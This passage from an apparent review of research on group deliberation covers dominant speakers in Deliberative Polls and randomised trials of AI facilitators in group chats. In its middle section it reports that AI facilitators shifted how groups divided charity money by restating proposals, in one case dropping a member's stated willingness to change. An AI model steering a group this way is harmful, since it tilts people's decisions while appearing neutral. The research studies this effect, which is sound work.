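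The figures are also less certain than they look. The model assumes that the variance in speaking time is about equal to the mean, but on day one it was about 200 times the mean. The estimate that men spoke 33 to 36 per cent longer that day is therefore far too narrow a range. Men probably did speak longer, since they also took 27 per cent more turns that day and 33 per cent more the next.

Kim then applied the domination measure from the pooled polls, using eleven definitions of advantage. Groups moved towards the advantaged members in 48 to 58 per cent of cases, including 55 per cent for men and 58 per cent for white men with the most schooling. Kim considers these rates similar to the earlier ones and concludes that advantaged participants did not sway the groups.

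That conclusion may be slightly too strong. Ten of the eleven figures were above 50 per cent, whereas all four in the pooled polls were below it. Groups moved towards the men in 248 of 448 cases, and a fair coin would give a result that high only a little over 1 per cent of the time. But each group supplied three or five of the cases, and the eleven definitions overlap, so the evidence is weaker than this calculation suggests. These percentages also give a tiny shift the same weight as a large one. There may have been a small tilt towards advantaged members in this event, but it would be much smaller than the gap in speaking time.

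### Pressure from the most vocal members

Kim also ran the test that comes closest here to addressing dominant participants. For this test, Kim identified the people who talked most, regardless of sex or schooling. Kim gave each member a score that combined speaking time, number of turns, number of supported arguments and formality of language, and counted the top quarter of each group, usually two or three people, as its vocal members.

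Kim defined the *pressure* on a member as the gap between that member's opinion and the vocal members' opinions, all measured in the survey before the event. Suppose two people start with the same opinion, but one joins a group whose vocal members agree and the other joins a group whose vocal members strongly disagree. If vocal members move others toward their own opinions, the second person should change more. The comparison is reasonable because participants joined groups by order of arrival, which was more or less random.

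Pressure had a statistically significant effect on opinions about two of the eight proposals. On ranked-choice voting, members moved 0.22 points on a 0-to-10 scale towards the vocal members for each point of difference between them. On whether a proposed Civilian Climate Corps should give priority to vulnerable communities, the estimate had the opposite sign (−0.34). People with less schooling seemed to follow the vocal members more than others did on a minimum income and a wealth tax, but less than others on funding the climate corps.

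The estimates did not mostly point in the same direction, as they should have if talking a lot reliably brought influence. But the margins of error were around 0.2 to 0.3 in either direction, wide enough to hide a moderate influence on any one proposal. The main estimates also strictly describe only the model's reference group, women of colour studying for a bachelor's degree.

### Reasons, replies and reshuffled opinions

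What people say may change opinions more reliably than how long they talk. *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* (Westwood, 2015) analysed an online Deliberative Poll on the 2004 US presidential primaries, in which 284 people met for five one-hour discussions. The study recorded who said what to whom and how well each speaker justified it. Well-justified arguments addressed to a particular person consistently predicted that person's change of opinion, and did so better than gains in knowledge or a general drift towards extreme positions.

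Westwood's explanation is that people pay closer attention when someone speaks to them directly. A speaking queue may therefore have a drawback, because a member of the Stanford platform who wants to answer an argument may have to wait while three other people make unrelated points. But the study was observational, and people may choose to argue with those who already seem open to persuasion. Westwood also leaves open whether listeners weigh the reasons or merely take a well-developed argument as a sign that the speaker knows the subject. If they do the latter, a fluent speaker with poor reasons could be just as persuasive.

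Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, looked for signs that people had reconsidered their views and not merely drifted along with everyone else. Their measure, *opinion mixing*, uses Kendall's τ, which is the share of participant pairs in which the more favourable person stayed more favourable afterwards, minus the share in which the order reversed.

For example, three people rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If each moves halfway towards 10, they end at 6, 7.5 and 9. All three pairs of people keep their order, so τ is 1. If they end at 7, 4 and 6 instead, two of the three pairs have reversed, so τ is −1/3, and the lower value means more mixing.

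The researchers compared participants in two large events, run with Meta in 2022 and 2023, with people who only answered the surveys. In 2022, the median τ across questions was 0.248 for 6,342 participants and 0.296 for the comparison group. Mixing was greater among participants on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of 44 in 2023. The difference was modest. In 2022, about 38 per cent of pairs of participants reversed their order, compared with 35 per cent of pairs in the comparison group.

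This result could occur even if dominant speakers swayed their groups, because the researchers calculated τ across the whole event, not within each group. A group that follows one person tends to keep its order. But if one group followed a forceful supporter and another followed a forceful opponent, people in the two groups would change places and mixing would rise. τ can't distinguish this kind of influence from independent thought.

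Goyal and colleagues also had a language model rate 6,232 statements from Shaping Our Future, the event that Kim studied, as opposed (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2). When the average statement about a proposal was one point more supportive, the group's average opinion of it rose by an extra 1.6 points on the scale from 0 to 10. Among people who said nothing about that proposal, the extra rise was 1.2 points. The link was stronger when speakers backed up their points with examples or anecdotes, but new ideas made no clear difference.

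This seems to conflict with Kim's results. Each statement counted equally in the average, so someone who made a third of the statements had a third of the weight in the average that predicted the group's shift. But Kim used the opinions speakers held before the event, while Goyal and colleagues used what speakers said during it. By then the briefing materials might have changed people's minds, which would explain both the supportive statements and the later shift in opinion. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. Kim's pressure test found no consistent pull, and it largely avoids this problem because its first survey came before the briefings.

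### Sex and schooling as stand-ins for confidence

The domination results are about sex, race, schooling and income. Each of these categories includes both confident and hesitant people, so groups could always follow their most confident member without the measure showing it. If the most confident person were a man in half the groups and a woman in the other half, and everyone else adopted that person's view, some groups would move towards the men's starting average and others away from it. The average D could then be close to zero.

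Kim's own figures support this objection. Sex, race and schooling together accounted for only 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in speaking time, so nearly all of the variation was among people of the same sex, race and schooling. Some of it is probably due to personality, as in the maths groups described earlier.

The team designed the domination measure to test whether socially advantaged people use public deliberation to impose their views, as critics worry. The 21 polls show no general tendency of that kind, which matters for fairness whether or not the advantaged people are also confident. However, the measure can't show what happens when a group contains one very assertive member.

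Kim's test of vocal members avoids part of the problem because it is based on how people took part, not who they are. But vocal members don't necessarily sound sure. Three of the four parts of the score (speaking time, turns and supported arguments) were almost perfectly correlated, so the score mostly measures how much a member talks. The fourth, formality of language, depends on features such as how often a speaker uses articles and prepositions. A member who talks for ten minutes and hedges every sentence would score high, while one who says "This will never work" and nothing else would score low.

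Researchers could run a more direct test by rating how certain each member sounds in the recordings and checking whether groups move towards the starting opinions of the most certain members. They could use D for this, because it can be calculated for any subgroup. The records of Shaping Our Future would allow the test because they link what each person said to that person's survey answers, but neither Kim nor Goyal and colleagues measured how certain the speakers sounded.

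## Randomised trials of AI facilitators in live group chats

Unlike Stanford's automated moderator, which keeps a queue and a timer, an AI facilitator responds to what people say. It can ask a hesitant member to go on, but it can also repeat a confident member's claim to the whole group. In three randomised trials, AI facilitators drew contributions from silent members, shifted how groups divided money and, in one trial, helped groups choose the right option. None of the trials showed that the most active members held back. The researchers didn't study members who were both dominant and confident, so the trials offer only indirect evidence on how to handle them.

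### Contributions from silent members

Alsobay and colleagues recruited 1,475 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. They gave 281 groups of five a hidden-profile task in which each group chose one of three invented cities, Eldoron, Myloria or Cragnio, to host a sporting event like the Olympics. Each city had ten facts, and each member saw 14 or 15 of the 30. If each favourable fact counts as +1 and each unfavourable one as −1, Eldoron scores 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But on the facts each member saw, Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2, so all five members had reason to favour Myloria, the wrong city, at first.

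The groups then had ten minutes of text chat under one of four conditions, which the researchers assigned at random:

- 70 groups had no facilitator.
- 71 groups saw one message at the start, which told them that people might have different information and should share it.
- 70 groups had a sixth participant as a human facilitator.
- 70 groups had OpenAI's GPT-4o as an AI facilitator.

The human facilitators had the same core instructions as GPT-4o, and neither they nor the model had facts about the cities. They were ordinary participants, so the trial can't show how GPT-4o compares with a trained professional.

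The human facilitators sent nine messages on average, typically of nine words, while GPT-4o sent seven, averaging 79 words. In a typical discussion, 68 per cent of GPT-4o's messages addressed a member directly ("Red, we haven't heard from you"), compared with 25 per cent of the human facilitators' messages. Almost a quarter of the humans never addressed anyone in particular, perhaps because it is awkward to single out a stranger.

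Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. Members sent about the same number of messages in every condition, so the difference didn't come from longer discussions.

Most of the gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise have contributed nothing. The researchers counted the new facts each member added and compared the lowest and highest counts in each group. With GPT-4o, the lowest count was 0.41 facts higher than without a facilitator. All five members added at least one new fact in 61 per cent of GPT-4o's groups, compared with 47 per cent of groups with a human facilitator and 39 per cent of those with none. Among groups in which everyone contributed, the lowest count was about the same in all conditions, so GPT-4o apparently didn't get more out of members who were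 already saying a little.

The member who contributed the most new facts brought in about as many with GPT-4o as without it, with no measurable difference. That is a good result for this task, because a fact is equally useful whoever contributes it, and cutting that member short would have lost some facts. But the count is a poor measure of dominance, because someone who made the same case for Myloria ten times would add no new facts after the first time, however much of the discussion they took up.

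Participants rated GPT-4o better than the human facilitators at drawing out information, but also more distracting. They disagreed about being called on by name. One wrote that it reminded them to share more, while another felt "a bit pressured" and singled out. The discomfort falls on hesitant members, the people this practice is supposed to help.

### More facts but no better choices

Most members chose Eldoron in 31 per cent of groups without a facilitator, 21 per cent of those that saw the opening message, 30 per cent of those with a human facilitator and 23 per cent of those with GPT-4o. These differences could easily be due to chance. A rough 95 per cent interval for GPT-4o's effect runs from 23 percentage points worse than no facilitator to 6 points better, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

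A lack of information was only part of the problem. A simple count of the facts members mentioned would have favoured Eldoron in 63 per cent of GPT-4o's groups, but only 23 per cent chose it. Alsobay and colleagues also estimated how strongly facts about each city were associated with the group's choice. The association was almost twice as strong for Myloria, the early favourite, as for Eldoron. Members may have made up their minds while reading their own sheets and then discounted what they heard later.

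Nobody told participants to count every fact equally, so some of the "wrong" choices may have been reasonable. For example, someone could reasonably value local volunteers (a point for Myloria) more than pleasant breezes (a point for Eldoron).

The result still matters for unsure members, because the others may not take their information seriously even if a facilitator gets it into the discussion.

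### Felt and measured inclusion

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, by Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports experiments in which 879 people, in groups of three, discussed how to divide a donation among three charities, a question with no right answer. Each member set their own split before and after a five-minute chat. The researchers then gave $7,200 to charity according to the final splits, with more weight for groups that agreed more closely, so members had a reason to compromise.

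One experiment, with 204 people, compared three models given the same brief instructions. The other, with 675 people, used only Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared two styles of facilitation against having no facilitator. In the *summarising* style, the model recapped people's views and pointed out where they overlapped. In the *principles-based* style, it looked for six problems, such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons, and stepped in only when it found one. Each group did three rounds, one in each condition, in random order.

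Neither style significantly increased agreement. Agreement had little room to rise, since the median group without a facilitator already ended in complete agreement. The table shows average participation in each discussion.

| | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' turns, all three together | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Variance in members' turns | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
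| Members' words, all three together | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Facilitator's words | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The standard errors of the variances are about 0.2, so these figures give no evidence that either style made participation more or less equal. A variance of 2.22 means that members typically took about one and a half turns more or fewer than the average of five. Participation was fairly even to begin with, so a facilitator had little imbalance to correct.

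Participants nevertheless credited the facilitators with including everyone. When explaining their preference, 196 of those who preferred a facilitator mentioned inclusion, and one wrote that the facilitator had "made sure everyone was heard". People who preferred no facilitator didn't give this as a reason. Parisi and colleagues call the mismatch an "illusion of inclusion".

That may overstate how included people felt. When participants rated each round, they felt just as heard without a facilitator. Someone explaining why they liked a facilitator is likely to mention what facilitators are supposed to do, whether or not they had felt left out before. Quiet members may also have spoken no more often but received more replies, which a count of turns wouldn't show. Organisers can't conclude from comments like these that participation became more equal.

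The principles-based facilitator looked for uneven participation, which its instructions described as one or two people dominating while the third stays quiet. It was supposed to wait a bit and then "gently open space". It selected inviting a quiet member as its response 251 times, or about once per discussion. But it detected almost twice as many problems as it posted messages, so many of those invitations may never have reached the group.

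Measured by words written, the AI facilitator was sometimes the dominant participant. In the comparison of models, Gemini wrote 539 words in an average discussion, while the three members together wrote 116. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote nearly six times as many words as the members. Participants still preferred both models to Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, which posted only two messages in an average discussion.

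### Steering by repeating a proposal

The facilitators also changed how groups divided the money among charities. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the principles-based facilitator and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Neither difference is plausibly due to chance. Nothing in the instructions favoured or opposed any charity, and measuring only agreement would not have revealed the shift.

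After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues proposed that the facilitators steered groups by restating members' proposals. A restated figure may act as what psychologists call an *anchor*, a number that pulls people's later judgements towards it. If one member suggests giving a charity nothing and the facilitator repeats this to everyone, the group may start bargaining from zero. Repetition by an apparently neutral party may also make an unusual proposal look more legitimate. The shifts tended to be larger for charities on which members' splits had varied more without a facilitator, as expected if facilitators were repeating unusual proposals.

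In one discussion with Gemini, a member proposed 40 per cent for each of two animal charities and 20 per cent for an orphans' charity. Another had given each animal charity 50 per cent, but added "I can definitely change". Gemini repeated both splits to the group but left out the offer to change. The first member then said they could go up to 50 as well. Gemini proposed 50/50/0 to the group and asked whether anyone wanted to argue for giving the orphans a small share. Within about three minutes of the start, everyone had agreed to give the orphans nothing.

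The group might have made the same decision anyway, since all three members preferred animals. Still, a tentative suggestion became the group's decision after the facilitator repeated it without its qualification.

Restating can also work against the outlier. In a discussion facilitated by Claude 4.5 Haiku, one member wanted to give 70 per cent to the orphans' charity. Another posted a long, polished argument for a 40/30/30 split, and the third agreed. When the first member asked whether the group was putting the figure at 40, the model recapped the 40/30/30 proposal and suggested that this member was moving towards it, and the member agreed. The recap strengthened the side that already had the majority and the most elaborate argument.

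GPT-5 mini went further and computed averages. In one discussion, two members' figures for a charity in Sudan averaged 45 per cent. The third member asked for 70, which raised the average to 52. A request for 100 would have raised it to 62. Averaging therefore rewards members who overstate what they want, unless the others do the same. The model had also opened this discussion by suggesting three splits, which could act as anchors.

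The evidence that facilitators shifted donations is stronger than the evidence for how they did it, because conditions were assigned at random but the explanation comes from reading transcripts. The researchers did not test a facilitator that avoided restating proposals. Parts of the pattern also fit the explanation poorly. The larger fall came with the principles-based facilitator, although the other one was instructed to summarise. An anchor can also pull donations in either direction, so anchoring would lower the average only if the facilitators mostly repeated low figures for this charity. A bias in the model itself might produce a similar result.

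The researchers also did not measure how confident the proposing members were. Confident members may gain the most from restatement, since definite claims are easier to repeat. But the member who suggested giving the orphans nothing was openly willing to change, so being specific may be enough for a proposal to benefit from restatement.

One possible remedy is for the facilitator to ask questions and leave out figures. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a language model analyse 432 discussions and participants' feedback, then write its own facilitation rules. Under these rules, the facilitator was to stay silent during rapid exchanges, direct one question to one person, invite quieter members to speak and prefer questions to numerical templates.

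With these rules, the facilitator wrote 29 per cent fewer words than facilitators with handwritten instructions, and participants reported less friction. Ratings of feeling heard were almost the same (4.40 against 4.35 out of 5). The groups took part in separate studies, so the comparison wasn't randomised. It also doesn't show whether leaving out figures reduced steering.

### Choosing between a summary, a nudge and an objection

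Córdova and colleagues had more success with a facilitator that chose among three kinds of message. They gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task about hiring a professor. Each of three candidates was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching or funding. All members saw the ratings for the same four attributes, and each member also saw the ratings for two that nobody else did. Members knew that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. Candidate A had four, and B and C had three each.

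The facilitator used GPT-5 twice, once to decide what to do and once to write the message:

1. Every ten seconds, the software checked for new messages. If it found any, GPT-5 scored how helpful a summary, a nudge to a quiet member and a devil's-advocate objection would each be at that moment, from 0 to 100.
2. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that kind of message, in fewer than 75 words. Otherwise the facilitator stayed silent.
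3. If a member posted something in the meantime, the software discarded the draft and started again with the latest conversation.

The instructions listed cues for each score. A summary should score higher when members discuss several things at once or start repeating themselves. A nudge should score higher when one or two people dominate and someone else hasn't spoken for eight to ten lines, or when a member has made only general remarks. An objection should score higher when everyone agrees quickly and nobody has raised a doubt. A recent message of the same kind should lower the score, so that the facilitator doesn't repeat itself.

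Suppose two members are leaning towards B while the third has said nothing for ten lines. GPT-5 might score a summary at 40, a nudge at 85 and an objection at 65, so the facilitator would nudge the third member. If the nudge had scored 68, below the threshold of 70, the facilitator would have said nothing. The researchers chose this threshold with the help of pilot conversations and acknowledge that it needs better validation.

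The researchers counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for A. This happened in 15 of 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6 per cent) and 52 of 92 groups with one (56.5 per cent). The improvement was about 24 percentage points, with a rough 95 per cent interval of 7 to 41, so the benefit is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Participation stayed about as unequal as before. The Gini coefficient for words written, which is 0 when all members write the same number, averaged about 0.19 in every condition. A group would score about 0.19 if its three members wrote 47, 34 and 19 per cent of the words. The groups made better decisions without sharing airtime more equally, which is a reason not to judge a facilitator by airtime alone, at least where the aim is a correct decision.

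It is less clear which kind of message helped, because the facilitator could use all three. Nearly every participant saw a summary. The instructions suggested that a summary should count each candidate's exceptional ratings, and members needed exactly that count to find the right answer. The count probably helped a great deal here, but most real decisions aren't settled by counting.

The facilitator may also have helped groups to agree. The odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with a facilitator as without. In 11 of the groups with a facilitator, no member had seen enough facts to identify A as the best candidate, but 6 of those groups still chose A unanimously. Without a facilitator, 1 of 8 such groups did. Although these numbers are tiny, they suggest that some of the improvement came from agreement rather than better information. Encouraging agreement could be harmful,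 though, when a confident member is leading the group towards a wrong answer.

### Public and private messages

Half of the groups with an AI facilitator received its messages publicly in the chat. In the other half, each member had a separate facilitator whose messages only they could see. A private nudge might seem kinder to an unsure member because it doesn't single them out in front of the others.

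| | No facilitator | Private messages | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose correctly | 15 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 26 of 46 |
| Facts about the best candidate that one member held alone and the group discussed (out of 6) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Members who saw a nudge | – | 22% | 59% |
| Members who saw an objection | – | 56% | 76% |

Both versions led to the same number of correct decisions, though perhaps in different ways. Groups with public messages shared significantly more facts that only one member had held. Groups with private messages didn't, but they repeated facts everyone already knew about half as often as groups without a facilitator, after Córdova and colleagues adjusted for how much each group discussed. The two versions did not differ significantly on either measure, so it is too early to recommend public messages for drawing out information and private messages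 for keeping discussions focused.

In public groups, all three members could see each nudge, including the two it wasn't for. The larger share of members who saw a nudge in these groups therefore doesn't mean that the public facilitator nudged more people.

Participants rated the public version higher on all eight questions about the facilitator. The difference was significant on seven, and largest for how much they felt they were collaborating with it. Some people who received private messages disliked that the facilitator was telling each member something different. This concern applies especially to objections, because the private facilitator was instructed to build its case for a rival candidate around the facts that the particular member held. Private messages did not improve accuracy over public ones in this experiment, though other experiments have tested them more closely.

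### Why the results differ

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Parisi and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose a host city | Divide a donation | Choose a job candidate |
| Right answer | Yes, if every fact counts equally | No | Yes, by a rule that members knew |
| Before the chat | Every member's facts favour the same wrong city | Members have the same facts but different priorities | One member's facts favour the right candidate |
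| Group size | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Length of chat | 10 minutes | Up to 5 minutes | At least 5 minutes |
| Facilitator's instructions | Hear from everyone and tally pros and cons | Summarise, or respond to specific problems | Summarise, nudge or object, depending on the scores |
| Main outcome | Number of facts mentioned | Agreement between members | Unanimous vote for the right candidate |

In both hidden-profile trials, groups discussed more facts with an AI facilitator, at least when it posted publicly, but they made better decisions only in the hiring task. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the rough intervals for the two effects on decisions don't overlap.

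The facts each member started with probably explain much of the gap. In the hiring task, one member's facts favoured the right candidate and the other two members' facts each favoured a different wrong one, so the group had a reason to disagree and someone to argue for the right answer. In the city task, everyone's facts favoured Myloria, so a member who mentioned a good fact about Eldoron might still have preferred Myloria. Trouche and colleagues' puzzle experiments fit this explanation, because one member who had the right answer and could prove it often persuaded the rest.

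The hiring task also had a clear rule, so once the facts were in the chat, anyone could count the exceptional ratings and show the others which candidate had won. In the city task, members could keep arguing about how much humidity or nightlife should matter.

The facilitators also differed. The one in the hiring task used a newer model, could argue against early agreement, and spoke when the model judged that it would help instead of every 90 seconds. Its public version also had a list of which attributes each member held, though not the ratings, so it could ask the right person about funding. A facilitator in an ordinary meeting seldom knows who has the missing information. Because these features all changed together, the comparison can't show which of them would have helped the groups choosing a city.

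The definition of success in the hiring task may have made the effect look larger. The researchers counted a group as wrong if even one member dissented, so a facilitator could raise the success rate by persuading one last member. Alsobay and colleagues counted the majority's choice instead, and most of their groups were unanimous anyway.

Group size may explain why participation changed only in the city task. It is easier to stay silent in a group of five than in a group of three, and in 61 per cent of the five-person groups without a facilitator, at least one member added no new facts. The difference in measures may also matter, because a member who is asked to speak may replace small talk with a useful fact without writing more words.

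The charity groups had less to gain from facilitation. All their members had the same information, there was no right answer to find, and most groups agreed without help. A lack of improvement there doesn't mean a facilitator would be useless in a group that has a serious conflict or where one member knows facts the others don't.

### Dominant and confident members

None of these researchers asked a member to dominate the discussion, and none measured how confident each member sounded. They compared the spread of turns, words or facts across whole groups. As with the domination measure for Deliberative Polls, an unchanged average could hide opposite effects in different groups.

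In two of the trials, the facilitators' instructions mentioned domination, but only as a sign that someone else needed help. The principles-based facilitator responded by inviting the quiet member to speak, and the hiring facilitator with a nudge. Neither had instructions to ask a talkative member to wait, give reasons or say how sure they were.

The setting also made domination harder. The members were strangers who used colours, animals or other labels instead of names, so they had few clues to each other's status. In a text chat, nobody can interrupt, and several people can type at once. The women in Karpowitz and colleagues' groups lost influence partly through interruptions, which text-chat experiments can't reproduce. An AI has more to correct in spoken meetings. In *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026), a laboratory study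 of AI feedback to teams, speaking times looked more balanced with the AI, but there were too few groups to measure the effect precisely.

The newer study by Liu and colleagues comes a little closer, because one of its tasks gave members unequal power. Three people, randomly assigned to roles A, B and C, negotiated over real money, and any two could make a deal that left out the third. A and B could share $9, A and C $7, and B and C $5, while all three could share $10, so A had the strongest position. But everyone knew the payoffs, and nobody was told to talk more or sound more certain. All the groups also had a facilitator, and the researchers measured whether a group reached a deal, not how much A got.

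Researchers could test this directly by asking members privately how sure they are before the discussion, or giving one member a reason to feel sure, and then assigning groups to have a facilitator or not. They could check whether the facilitator repeats the surest member's proposals more than other people's and whether the group moves further towards that member. They could already do part of this with the records of the charity trial and Shaping Our Future by rating how certain each member sounded.

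## Experiments that address members privately or argue for missing views

An AI facilitator can write privately to individual members, for example to invite a quiet one to speak or ask a talkative one to hold back. It can also help people prepare alone before they meet, or argue for a view that nobody in the group is defending. In experiments, private invitations to quiet members evened out participation, but private criticism of talkative members seems to have changed little. When an AI presented a junior member's objections as its own, the junior member felt less safe than with no AI.

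### Inviting a quiet member to speak

*How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?* (Do, Kong and colleagues, 2022) tested different ways of inviting less active members to contribute. The researchers recruited 185 people online, in 42 groups of three to six, and gave each group 30 minutes of text chat to write an advertising slogan for a bake sale. Every six minutes, a rule-based chatbot in each chat counted each member's messages and distinct words, picked the member who was furthest behind on either count, and asked for more opinions or more detail.

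The message either named the quiet member or addressed everyone, and either the whole group or only the quiet member saw it. Control groups saw a general statement that balanced participation is important. The table shows participants' ratings of the chatbot and the Gini coefficient for members' messages, weighted by quality.

| Chatbot's message | Inequality of participation (Gini) | Embarrassing (1 to 7) | Intrusive (1 to 7) |
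|---|---|---|---|
| Names the member, public | 0.19 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Names the member, private | 0.11 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Addresses everyone, public | 0.10 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Addresses everyone, private | 0.13 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| General statement (control) | 0.15 | 4.1 | 4.3 |

Participation was significantly more equal with a private, named message or a public message to everyone than with public naming or the control statement. The total amount of discussion didn't differ measurably, so the greater equality wasn't simply the result of everyone saying less.

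Public naming had the worst balance, and 20 participants mentioned that it could embarrass people or make them withdraw. Do and colleagues suspect the effect depends on why someone is quiet. A reminder may be enough for a member who hasn't noticed their own silence, while one who lacks confidence may answer once and then go quiet again. They didn't measure confidence, so this is a guess. Public naming did work in the trial by Alsobay and colleagues, perhaps because silent members there had a sheet of facts to read from and didn't have to come up with a slogan.

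Participants rated private messages as less embarrassing than public ones. But they rated the control statement the most embarrassing, although it singled out nobody, so the scores may partly reflect general annoyance with the chatbot. Participants in the trial by Córdova and colleagues preferred public messages, but the private facilitator in that trial told each member something different, whereas this chatbot only asked members to contribute.

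Do and colleagues recommend the private, named message overall, although a public message to everyone balanced participation just as well. Twelve participants said that private named messages were easy to ignore, and 17 said that it was unclear who the public ones were for. The researchers suggest starting privately and switching to addressing everyone if the chatbot keeps picking the same person. None of the methods improved the slogans, and their ranking is uncertain because each condition had only seven groups.

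In another seven groups, the chatbot privately asked the most active member to bring in the quietest one. Many people replaced the suggested wording with something more natural, such as "@Kathy, what's your favorite at this point?" Participants found this less embarrassing and less intrusive than having the chatbot name people publicly. The private request also gives a talkative member a reason to stop and listen without criticising them. But it didn't make participation measurably more equal than public naming did, partly because some members ignored it. It also lets the person who talks most decide when to bring someone else in.

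### Telling a talkative member to hold back

Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Observe, Ask, Intervene*, tried more direct feedback. They built a "virtual co-host" for video meetings, also with fixed rules, and ran a study with 68 students in 12 groups. Each group ranked 15 items by how much they would help people survive in a lifeboat, and a randomly chosen host led the discussion. Seven groups had the co-host, which worked in three steps:

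1. It recorded how long each person spoke.
2. After at least eight minutes, and by the halfway point at the latest, it privately questioned everyone with below-average speaking time. It asked whether they felt able to express themselves, whether other members' behaviour inhibited them, and whether they had any feedback for the host.
3. If someone felt unable to express themselves, it privately sent the host some advice and a chart of speaking times. If someone felt inhibited by others, it also told whoever had spoken most to let others contribute more, with a chart comparing that person's speaking time with the average.

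Few people complained. In the first five groups with the co-host, the answers triggered criticism only twice, once because of a participant's input error. The researchers therefore triggered the criticism themselves in two further groups.

The researchers interviewed three of the students whom the co-host had identified as talking too much. Two had missed every message, even though the co-host sent an updated chart every four minutes. The third read the messages but felt "I'm being fair to people", citing times they had asked for input and given way on some opinions. A quieter member of the same meeting was frustrated that people were moving too fast for discussion.

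Hosts reacted in much the same way. One did 69 per cent of the talking and finished the meeting in about 13 minutes, compared with a median of 28. This host thought that quiet members would have spoken up if they had something to say.

Houtti and colleagues attribute this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when information conflicts with what they believe about themselves. Someone who sees themselves as a fair colleague can reduce the discomfort by deciding the criticism doesn't apply. A human colleague's disapproval might be harder to dismiss, but an AI puts little social pressure on people, and others can't see criticism sent in a private message. The researchers contrast their results with an earlier experiment by DiMicco and colleagues, in which talkative members spoke less when everyone could see a display of speaking times.

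A simpler explanation is that the chart measured speaking time, while the talkative student judged fairness by whether they had consulted people. Someone can talk far more than everyone else and still ask for their opinions, so the chart didn't contradict the student's belief. Feedback about a specific act, such as moving to the next item before anyone had replied, would be harder to explain away.

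Some of the scepticism may also have been justified. The co-host treated whoever had spoken most as talking too much, even when the difference was small. It told one host that some people hadn't felt comfortable expressing themselves, but the quietest member, who had spoken for ten seconds in over eight minutes, later said there had been no need to add anything.

Only one talkative member in these interviews had read the criticism, which is far too little evidence to conclude that private feedback doesn't work. The researchers suggest telling the talkative member that the message reflects another participant's view, without saying whose. This would add some social pressure without embarrassing them publicly, but the researchers haven't tested it.

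Students in groups with the co-host did rate their meetings better for communication and for the effects of status differences, even when the researchers left out groups where the co-host had criticised someone. The researchers suspect a placebo effect. The ratings don't show that talkative members behaved differently, and neither do the comments of participants who credited Google DeepMind's facilitators with including everyone.

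### Thinking it over with a chatbot first

It may be easier to influence members before they have taken a position in front of others. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* with 1,173 Americans in groups of three. Participants first spent seven minutes talking privately with a chatbot, answering similar questions alone in writing, or watching an unrelated video. Each group then had a ten-minute text chat about one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), police use of live facial recognition, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters.

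The chatbot was told to help people say what they thought and why, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. It could ask "How would this work in practice?" but was told not to keep asking for more reasons to support the same position, or to praise or criticise anyone's view.

A language model then scored every relevant message in the group chats on seven aspects of discussion quality, such as whether the speaker gave reasons and respected counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored an average of 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video (*d* = 0.31). About 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Writing alone produced no clear improvement.

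The gain came mainly from groups whose members disagreed at the start (*d* = 0.38). Groups that started in agreement showed almost no gain, but with only 88 such groups, a similar benefit remains possible. The main score was an average over messages, so members who wrote more counted for more. The effect was nearly the same when each member counted equally (*d* = 0.29).

There is no evidence that quiet or unsure members gained most. Li and colleagues didn't compare participants by how much they spoke, and they didn't ask how certain participants felt until after the preparation, so they couldn't identify those who had started out unsure. Participants in every condition sent about nine messages each, and those who had used the chatbot felt no more or less certain than the others.

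The study's closest evidence on quiet or hesitant people is a comparison of the spread of individual scores. The chatbot raised both low and high scores, whereas writing alone mainly raised the high ones. This suggests that the benefit wasn't limited to people who already argued well. But a low score doesn't show that someone is quiet or hesitant, because a person who repeats "I'm against it" ten times would also score low.

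People who said while preparing that they didn't know enough about the policy gave slightly weaker justifications in the discussion, though their overall scores weren't clearly lower. Helping people notice a gap in their knowledge without filling it may leave them with less to say.

### Preparation that makes people more attached to their position

Preparation could also give a member who is already certain better arguments and more confidence. Li and colleagues found a small sign of this among people who wrote alone, whose positions became slightly more extreme than those of people who watched the video (*d* = 0.14). The chatbot did not clearly make positions more extreme, and 30 per cent of its users changed their rating of the policy while preparing, compared with 17 per cent of those who watched the video. By the end of the discussion, opinions had moved by similar amounts in all conditions.

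A chatbot that encourages people more may have a different effect. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) studied *pre-mediation*, in which a mediator talks to each side separately before they negotiate. Thirty-eight students prepared for an imaginary dispute with two flatmates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty spoke for eight to ten minutes with an AI mediator based on GPT-4o and 18 with professional human mediators.

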